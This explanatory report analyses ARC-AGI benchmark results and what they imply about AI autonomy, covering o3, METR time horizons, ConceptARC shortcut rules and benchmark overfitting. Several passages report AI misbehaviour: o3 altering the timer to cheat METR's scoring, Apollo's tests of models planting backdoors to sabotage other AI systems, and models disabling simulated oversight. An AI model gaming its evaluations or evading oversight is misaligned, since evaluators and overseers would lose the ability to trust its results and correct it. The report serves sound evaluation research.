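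Bengio's firmest conclusion was that the results were evidence that AI capabilities might keep advancing fast or even accelerate, and that giving a model more computing power for each problem could overcome earlier limits. The extra computing power made models more expensive to use, but DeepSeek's R1 had just shown that researchers were bringing such costs down. He wrote that these trends "could have profound implications for AI risks", and that the o3 results were relevant to loss of control, among other things. The results also made it more urgent to understand how far AI companies' own use of AI might speed up AI development. He added that no information yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

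This is a careful use of trend evidence from several benchmarks. Its weak point is the word "relevant". Bengio's reason for applying it to cyber-attacks and biological weapons was that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of those risks. But the science and programming tests support that argument, and the puzzles add little to it. He gave no comparable reason why better abstract reasoning should make loss of control more likely.

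### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI had described. The public version could read images, had less computing power for each answer, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, although some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public.

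On the semi-private set, the public o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize did not count this result because the model tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first. If the missing answers counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%. On ARC-AGI-2, the public o3 scored below 3%.

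Anyone who expected the released o3 to score 87.5% therefore overestimated it by more than 30 points on the same test. OpenAI had changed the model, its training and its computing power together, so it is impossible to tell how much each change mattered. Even so, the released model's 53% was about ten times GPT-4o's score.

The main source on autonomy and AI research is the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on safety tests that OpenAI published with the two models in April 2025. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither o3 nor the smaller o4-mini reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

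On self-improvement, o3 did well when tasks were short and clearly specified. It got nearly perfect marks on coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews for research engineers. A version trained not to refuse requests fixed 71% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time. The launch version reproduced 44% of the code changes in a test drawn from OpenAI staff's own work, more than any earlier model. But o3 did worse than o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, on PaperBench, the closest of these tests to independent research. Models had to reproduce 20 recent AI papers from scratch, and o3 scored 18% to o1's 23%.

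METR had access to earlier versions of o3 and o4-mini for 15 days. It measures autonomy by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. According to OpenAI's summary, o3's time horizon at 50% success was about an hour and a half, longer than any other public model's and above METR's projection from past trends. The previous leader, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 54 minutes, according to the forum discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*.

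METR also found that o3 tried to cheat the scoring in about 1% of its runs. On a task to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. METR scored successful cheating as zero. It did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but warned that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance.

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, reported a larger change. It instructed models to sabotage other AI systems, for example by planting hidden backdoors. On average, o3 scored 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.05 for the older and smaller o3-mini. Because the models were told to sabotage, the scores measure ability rather than inclination. Apollo ran some of the tests only once.

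Autonomy had thus risen faster than the earlier trend, as the ARC result might have led people to expect, but it had not risen on anything like the same scale. Percentages and hours are hard to compare directly, so it helps to see how the two models released together ranked on each test:

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, low effort | 41% | 21% |
| ARC-AGI-1, medium effort | 53% | 42% |
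| METR time horizon | about 1 hour 30 minutes | about 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Reproducing OpenAI staff's code changes | 44% | 39% |
| PaperBench | 18% | 24% |

At low effort, o3 scored twice as high as o4-mini on ARC-AGI-1, but its time horizon was only slightly longer and it scored lower on PaperBench, which tests reproducing research. A company that had used ARC scores to decide which model was better at AI research would have picked o3, despite its lower PaperBench score. However, two models are a very small sample, and the reasoning settings varied between tests.

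### The case for an early warning

The o3 preview was an early demonstration of a method that drove much of the progress in AI in 2025. Developers trained models to reason at length, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and then let them use more computing power on each problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits such reasoning systems with the year's gains on complex tasks in mathematics, coding and science. o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 showed this change four months before anyone published a measurement of the model's autonomy.

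AI autonomy then grew quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth outside programming, on mathematics and science questions. Someone who took Chollet's advice in December 2024 and revised all their intuitions about AI would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who waited for the system card, which said that o3 had crossed no threshold.

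This foresight may not have depended on ARC. The o3 preview had also made large gains on mathematics and programming tests, so a reader without the ARC score would probably have reached the same conclusion about pace. The more precise forecast came from measuring autonomy itself, and nobody could have worked out its date from a percentage of puzzles solved. In an April 2025 forum discussion of METR's results, a commenter calculated that if time horizons kept doubling from o3's level every three and a half months, as the recent trend suggested, they would reach 16 hours in about a year and exceed what METR's tasks could measure. METR's warning came almost 13 months later.

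### The case for a method suited to checkable puzzles

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it easily can with ARC puzzles. OpenAI had this method and practice puzzles in the same format. On this view, the jump in o3's score showed that the method works on checkable puzzles, but could not establish that o3 has a general ability to adapt to novelty.

The strongest evidence is the released o3's score on ARC-AGI-2, which was less than 3%. The format is the same as ARC-AGI-1's, and the average person gets 60%. A harder test lowers anybody's score, but a fall almost to zero is surprising in a system that had supposedly learned to adapt. Chollet's own announcement also mentioned that a large number of low-compute competition programs, combined, could now score 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private set. That is between o3's two ARC-AGI-1 scores, though on different puzzles,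 and it would be odd to treat those programs as a step towards autonomous AI.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes success on ARC-AGI-1 to search, accumulated libraries and pattern matching, and finds no system that discovers new abstractions as people do. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also think AI reasoning is still limited by how well a model's knowledge covers the subject. This view is more guarded than what Chollet wrote about o3.

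A commenter in the METR discussion predicted that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies can train on, but only every seven months on realistic ones. The reasons given, also quoted in *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, included day-to-day experience with METR's own code, where models were improving less than on tests. The models' tendency to cheat also supported the prediction, because it suggested that training was rewarding some behaviour with no use in real work. The weak PaperBench result fits this prediction. The same may be true of o3's poor results on METR's AI-research tasks, but a participant in another thread, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, pointed out that these covered only five tasks, compared with almost 200 in the broader set.

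METR's later measurements don't settle the dispute, because METR's tasks are also well specified and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole. Both sides would therefore have predicted the rise to 16 hours.

The narrow reading better explains why the ARC score exaggerated what o3 could do on its own. But a method that worked only on checkable problems would still bring dangerous capabilities closer, because much hacking and some AI research are checkable too. Bengio was right to treat the result as a reason for urgent study, whichever reading is correct.

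### Benchmarks in the 2026 safety report

By the report's second edition, in February 2026, one volume a year had been judged too slow. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that reasoning models were "a recent development with uncertain implications" when the first edition appeared, and announces updates between editions.

ARC-AGI is not in the new edition's chart of key benchmarks, which shows one programming test, two in mathematics and one in science. Bengio and colleagues are also more sceptical of such scores. They describe an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Many benchmarks are outdated, contaminated or narrow, and laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Tests can also understate what a system can do, because performance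 depends heavily on the examples and the wording of the prompt. Evaluators can therefore rarely show with confidence that a system is unable to do something dangerous.

The authors found experts divided on whether reasoning gains would carry over to other fields, and most of the evidence still came from mathematics and programming. For loss of control, they relied on more direct evidence, such as experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight. Their list of seven relevant capabilities, which is not meant to be complete, includes deception, evading oversight and autonomous replication, but not solving unfamiliar puzzles. They concluded that current systems could not yet cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

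That conclusion drew on evidence published before December 2025, when the best systems completed half of the software tasks that take a person just over two hours. Three months after the edition was published, METR reported that its own tasks had become too short.

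## ConceptARC: do correct answers come from the intended rules?

A high ARC score is evidence of abstract reasoning only if the model used abstract reasoning to reach its correct answers. ARC Prize grades only the final grid, so its scores don't show how a model reached it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) therefore required models to state a rule along with each answer. The models included the released version of OpenAI's o3, not the preview that scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

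### Stating the rule as well as the answer

The study used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) worried in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that the original ARC puzzles might be too hard to be useful for research. The ConceptARC puzzles are meant to be easy for people and cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks.

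The models received each task either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. o3 ran at low and medium reasoning effort, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ran only at medium. Every model had one attempt per task. The human results come from the 2023 study, in which members of the public saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers in an editing tool.

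| Correct grids | Text | Text and Python | Images | Images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

With text at medium effort, o3 did slightly better than people. With images, the only format people were given, it solved almost nothing unless it could use Python, which gave it access to image-processing software. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found that the version of GPT-4 that reads images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

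One member of the team then classified each rule, and another reviewed the decision. A "correct-intended" rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designer had in mind. A "correct-unintended" rule fits them without using that concept, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit them. The team judged Gemini's and Claude's rules for all 480 tasks only at medium effort with Python, so the table uses that setting for all three models, with text input. It covers only correct grids.

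| Rule behind a correct grid | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Just over 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

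### Shortcut rules

In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep whatever is between them. A human participant wrote exactly that, and Claude gave the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, smallest first, break ties by the number that encodes the colour, and remove the first two. This fits every demonstration, but only by coincidence, because the colour numbers are arbitrary. (o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every demonstration.)

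An invented version with three squares of equal size shows how Gemini's rule can work and then fail. The numbers are the colours:

| | Top | Middle | Bottom | Intended rule keeps | Gemini's rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Test | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Gemini's answer to the real task was wrong too. But a rule of this kind can give the right answer. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a line of colours. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort their numbers and return the second smallest. Gemini's rule was very similar. Both produced the correct grid, which would get full marks under ordinary ARC scoring.

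Some shortcuts don't involve colour numbers. Claude identified the bottom shape in an overlapping pile as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. Some of o3's rules just listed a separate case for each demonstration. One puzzle had only two plausible outputs, so a rule that missed the intended concept would still give the right answer about half the time. Shortcuts were most common in the puzzles about overlapping shapes. When these were presented as text, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were shortcuts.

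Beger and colleagues also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the specific digits used in the puzzles. They replaced each digit, which is an arbitrary label, with a punctuation mark or other symbol in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. The model's scores in two runs fell by about 14 points, from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 its score fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the digits. Punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, and the experiment was preliminary.

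### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A lucky guesser performs better than their competence suggests, and a mathematician without her glasses performs worse. ConceptARC scores overstated competence in some cases and understated it in others.

This can be seen by comparing each model's accuracy with the share of all 480 tasks for which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. For text, the rule figures below combine the study's separate percentages for correct and incorrect grids. All figures are for medium effort with Python.

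| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, by 18 and 14 points respectively. It did not overstate this for Claude, which often stated the intended rule but then produced a wrong grid, or a right one in the wrong format. o3's accuracy was 20 points higher than Claude's, yet the two found the intended rule equally often. This similarity was probably not due to chance, because when the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times without Python, all three models stated the intended rule 56% to 60% of the time, although their accuracy ranged from 61% to 74%.

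With images, accuracy understates all three models' abstract reasoning. They often misjudged the size of the grid, misplaced objects or confused colours, and the team found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. The gap between correct grids and correct rules was even wider without Python. At medium effort, only 5.6% of o3's grids were correct, but it stated the intended rule on about 30% of the tasks. The 5.6% therefore mostly measures how well o3 reads images rather than how well it reasons abstractly.

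### How far to trust the stated rules

A model's explanation may not describe how it found the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers several studies that cast doubt on the reasoning text models write before they answer. In one, researchers at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Melanie Mitchell, the senior researcher on the ConceptARC study, agrees that such text doesn't necessarily show how a model reached its answer. The models in her study gave their rules in their answers, not in their reasoning text, but the same doubt applies to those rules and to the working notes of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

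Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the stated rule and found that it did in over 90% of the cases they examined, including 98% of o3's with text. For correct answers, this is limited evidence that the model used the rule it stated, because the intended rule and a successful shortcut give the same grid.

The wrong answers are more informative. When tasks were given as text, about half of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. If o3 had used the intended rule and only described it badly, most of those grids should have been right. So the unintended rules probably shaped the answers, at least in these cases.

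Classifying the rules also requires judgment. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly good agreement, and random disagreement of this size would not produce a gap between 27% and 7%.

The human figure is less certain. Almost 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or unclear, and if all of those had been shortcuts, the human share would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since 91% of the rules the team could classify were intended. But people saw pictures and had no colour numbers to exploit, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models use shortcuts than that people avoid them.

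Another objection is that a rule need not be humanlike to work. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it was more productive to talk about what models can do than how they do it. Mitchell partly agrees, citing AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which relies on statistical associations that nobody understands but that seem to work. She still wants "the right answer for the right reason", especially where nobody can easily check the answer.

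The study's categories don't fully capture this difference, because an unintended rule may be sound. In one puzzle about containment, Gemini treated empty cells as outside a shape if they were connected to the edge of the grid. The team classed this rule as unintended, but it is a good definition of "outside" and would work for a shape of any size or colour. Sorting by colour number, by contrast, fails if the colours are renumbered. Both rules count equally towards the share of unintended rules, so that share overstates how many rules were fragile.

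### Follow-up tests on 2026 models

The three models in the main study date from 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the rule-by-rule judging on newer ones. Two studies from autumn 2026 come close to doing so, but neither includes the leading models of late 2026.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the rule in other ways. Models had to write the rule as a program, say which of five examples followed it, make up a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five extra tests on only 38% to 58% of them. Part of this drop comes from requiring a pass on every test, since a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 33%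 of the time.

The researchers also found that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. On puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had written a correct program, about 18% of its attempts to make up a new example were wrong. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. That figure is less informative, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct rule. Each test took place in a fresh session, so the model couldn't see its program, and there are no human results for comparison. Even so, the 18% error rate suggests that GPT-5.4's grasp of rules it could write down was unreliable.

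On 50 new puzzles, the five models in the study passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Their ordinary accuracy also fell sharply, to 17–64%. Beger, Yi and Mitchell think these puzzles are harder than ARC-AGI-1, so the fall reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks for the same 16 concepts and gave them to models that anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC but 63.5% on the new tasks, which the researchers judged no harder. They suspect that the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, were in the training data.

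Each new task has ten test grids, which helps expose shortcuts, because a rule that works by coincidence will seldom solve all ten. Qwen solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks and all ten in only 23%. Simple mistakes also lower the second figure, since a model that knew every rule but got one grid in ten wrong would complete only about 35% of the tasks.

The same study has some evidence on the other side. Mondorf and colleagues found that tasks requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations inside the models. In Qwen, a task's representation was closer to that of a task with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Restricting the comparison to tasks that looked alike reduced this only to 72%. The model therefore seems to represent something more general than the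 look of the grids, though the researchers haven't shown that it uses these representations to answer.

### Shortcuts and dangerous capabilities

Using a high ARC score as rule-in evidence for autonomy assumes that the rules the model used to get the score will also work in unfamiliar settings. Some shortcuts won't, so the score is weaker evidence. It is still some evidence, because even o3 stated the intended rule on more than half of the ConceptARC tasks.

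How much a shortcut matters also depends on the threat. A cyber-attack only has to work against its target, whether or not the reasoning behind it was humanlike. An attacker can also keep trying, whereas the models in this study had one attempt and no feedback. Fragile rules therefore matter little in such an attack, but they would matter more in a long task where mistakes are hard to notice or undo, such as keeping a copy of a model running undetected on an outside server.

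Skill at finding shortcuts can also be a problem in itself. When o3 tampered with the timer in METR's tests, it scored well without doing what the test was meant to measure, as a model does when it solves a puzzle by a shortcut. The resemblance is loose, because a puzzle shortcut isn't cheating and the model can't know which of several rules that fit the puzzle the designer had in mind.

Access to Python raised o3's score on the image tasks from 5.6% to 29.2%. An evaluator who had tested o3 only on images, without tools, might have concluded that it could barely reason about abstract patterns, even though it outscored people in text. Anyone trying to misuse a model would choose the format and tools that suit it best, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the evaluator has done the same.

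## ARC-AGI-2: what a score shows once developers train for the test

A model may find a puzzle's intended rule because it has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 so that such practice would not help, and ARC Prize launched it on 24 March 2025. Within 20 months the best score rose from 3% to nearly 96%, and the benchmark's makers came to believe that models were overfitted to it.

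### Built to resist search and memorisation

ARC-AGI-1 had been vulnerable to brute-force search, so ARC Prize removed from the new evaluation sets every puzzle that any entry had solved in the 2020 competition. The designers also looked for near-duplicates and dropped one puzzle of a pair if a single program would probably solve both.

They then designed puzzles around things that reasoning models did badly. Some puzzles combine several rules, and others have steps that depend on earlier ones, so the solver can't place the fifth object before the first four. In some, a rule changes with context. For example, shapes stack on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline. The last type defines its own symbols. A coloured rectangle with two holes, for instance, might mean that every shape with two holes should take that colour. Models tended to check such rectangles for symmetry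 and miss that they were symbols.

At first, AI systems scored very poorly on ARC-AGI-2. The program that won the 2020 ARC competition scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version of o3 did not do much better on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. The average human participant solved 66% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks they attempted.

However, cheap search still seems able to solve some of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that reproduce the demonstrations. Built-in pattern detectors guide its search, making it less crude than those of 2020. The program solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%), for a small fraction of a cent each.

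### From 3% to 95.8%

The 2025 figures below come from Chollet and colleagues and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The February and April 2026 figures come from AI Stats, a third-party tracker, and the rest come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
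| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The benchmark no longer separates the leading models. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, so the difference between GPT-6's and GPT-6.2's scores is one puzzle.

Small teams made similar progress in ARC Prize's annual competition, where systems run offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%.

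### How the puzzles stopped being new

The simplest preparation is to train on the published puzzles. ARC Prize invites developers to train on its public training set, but the public evaluation set is meant for testing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the model had been trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic corrected the card to say that it had combined the public training and test puzzles, split them again, and trained on the new split. The original card also had a chart showing scores on the public test puzzles, some of which the model may therefore have been trained on. Anthropic replaced these with scores on the semi-private set, which it had not used for training.

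The correction did not change Opus 4.5's score of 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, because that score came from unpublished puzzles. Anthropic also said that the model "did not undergo any training specifically for ARC-AGI-2". That is only partly reassuring, because the two versions share a format and 400 of ARC-AGI-2's public training puzzles come straight from ARC-AGI-1.

A developer who runs out of published puzzles can make more. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method in which a model invents similar puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model has seen something close to almost any puzzle a designer might draw, so it has little left to work out during the test. The winning entry in the 2025 competition relied heavily on generated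 puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar has happened with the leading commercial models, whether or not their developers intended it.

The published evidence for this belief is thin. In its analysis of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) quoted a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's software assigns those colours to 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, so the model must have recognised the format and recalled the colour scheme from training. This proves that the model was exposed to ARC material, which is all over the internet, but not that Google generated puzzles or that the exposure raised the score. ARC Prize thinks the exposure helped but could not tell by how much.

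The best clue to the size of the effect is the experiment in which Beger and colleagues swapped the digits for other symbols, which lowered GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2. If the whole drop came from losing the familiar digits, familiarity with them accounted for between a quarter and almost half of the original score. Nobody has published the same test on the models that score above 90%.

Developers can also build software around the format. In a refinement loop, a model proposes a program for the puzzle, the software runs it on the demonstrations, and the model revises it until it gets every demonstration right. According to Chollet and colleagues, the company Poetiq put such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more elaborate version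 for the 2026 competition. Several agents write and test programs separately, then a "refiner" inspects their work and revises the answers. The full system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard.

These loops work because every ARC puzzle comes with worked examples that can be used to check a guess. A model trying to stay hidden from its developer would have no such examples. However, the leading models' official scores don't depend on such loops, because ARC Prize by default gives the models no tools or harness on this benchmark. The models still do some similar checking within their own reasoning.

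### What a hidden test set can and cannot do

Hidden puzzles protect against memorised answers because a model can't memorise an answer that has never been published. Memorisation is a real problem on other benchmarks. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 237, to a question from a well-known mathematics competition, even though the working it had just written should have led to 60,671. Rephrased questions and solutions had stayed in its training data despite the company's filters.

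Hidden puzzles don't protect against practice on the type. Some invented scores for one model show the difference:

| Preparation | Public puzzles | Hidden puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Memorised the public answers | 100% | 40% |
| Practised on a million similar puzzles | 90% | 90% |

A model that has memorised the public puzzles will score higher on them than on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize checks for this gap. For example, it verifies an outside team's system on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two scores are within three points of each other. A model that had practised on a million similar puzzles would easily pass this check, because the practice would raise both scores.

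The designers matched the sets carefully, which makes this worse because practice that helps on one helps on all. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that future hidden puzzles will have to differ in kind from the published ones. As a result, outsiders will learn less from testing on the public set.

Filters for contaminated training data have the same limitation. One Anthropic filter removes documents that share more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test. It is designed to catch copies, so a newly generated puzzle with the same rule but a different picture would probably get through.

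Some semi-private puzzles may also leak over time, as ARC Prize admits. To guard against this, it relies on AI companies' agreements to keep no data and on releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. Leaks are probably not the main reason for the high scores, because the offline systems reached 91.25% on a private set that ARC Prize has not sent to AI companies. The competition uses this set for its final ranking.

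### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ARC Prize declined in June 2026 to run its official tests on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

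ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, dated 9 June, which is presumably the model's release date rather than the test date. There seems to be no public explanation of what changed. Anthropic may have made an exception, or ARC Prize may have accepted the risk. In the second case, Anthropic's servers stored the puzzles for up to a month, which is a reason to be slightly more cautious about later Claude scores. The 89.2% is not suspicious, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored higher a month later.

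Other evaluators of Fable 5 had a different problem because Anthropic's filters blocked many questions about biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI engineering, or passed them to an older model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when the older model answered the blocked questions and 56% when they counted as failures. Grid puzzles are unlikely to trigger these filters. But the filters cover the subjects that matter most for dangerous capabilities, and the lower score can't rule out a danger because it reflects the safeguard rather than the model's ability.

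### Is practice legitimate?

There is a good case that training on a class of problems is ordinary learning. Students prepare for exams with past papers, and people still accept their results as genuine if they can then solve new questions. ARC Prize itself regards the new kind of overfitting as a by-product of real progress, because older language models could not have adapted their training to unfamiliar puzzles. Whether a model's skill comes from practice or quick thinking also makes no difference to most customers.

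This defence is correct about the puzzles, since GPT-6.2 can solve nearly all puzzles of this type. But by Chollet's definition, a correct answer shows less intelligence if the model has practised on similar puzzles, because practice adds to its experience and lowers the generalisation difficulty. Judging how a model would cope with an unfamiliar dangerous task requires a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense, which the percentage score no longer provides.

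Changing the format is one way to test how far training for ARC-AGI-2 carries over. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.43% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the games also require exploration and the scoring penalises wasted moves.

Guanghan Ning built a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. On ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, Opus 5 and Fable 5 score about 90% and Kimi K3 scores 60%. Opus 5 did very well on a Witness game with common mechanics but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on a particular genre. Greg Kamradt, the president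 of ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning. He is right that one person's benchmark can't settle the question, but the burden of proof should be on anyone who extends a score to tasks unlike the test.

The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is better evidence of danger than any single score. It shows that several companies could master a well-defined, checkable class of problems in under two years, even though the benchmark's designers had tried hard to prevent preparation and had hidden the test. The Decoder similarly concluded that AI laboratories can now hit almost any abstract target by combining computing power, generated data and search. Finding software flaws is also a checkable task for which developers can generate practice problems, but a high ARC-AGI-2 score is little evidence of whether a given model has had that practice.

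Anthropic based its own judgement of Opus 4.5's autonomy on AI research tasks and a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, not on the ARC result. None of the 18 thought the model could fully replace a junior remote researcher. Anthropic had planned to rule out the danger if the model scored below certain thresholds on the tasks, but Opus 4.5 roughly reached those thresholds, so the company needed the survey.

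## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months

By spring 2026 ARC Prize believed that practice on similar puzzles had undermined both of its grid-puzzle benchmarks. In March it launched a replacement, ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. Every leading model scored below 1%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, but it scored 62.7% when ARC Prize ran it with different software around it. The strength of the result as evidence of autonomy depends on which score is used.

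### Games without instructions

Each game has at least six levels. The player knows which actions are available from a set of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A model's instructions are little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes ls20, one of the first games. The player moves around a map and has to change a symbol until it matches an object, then bring the symbol to that object. Nobody tells the player that the symbol matters or that there is anywhere to take it.

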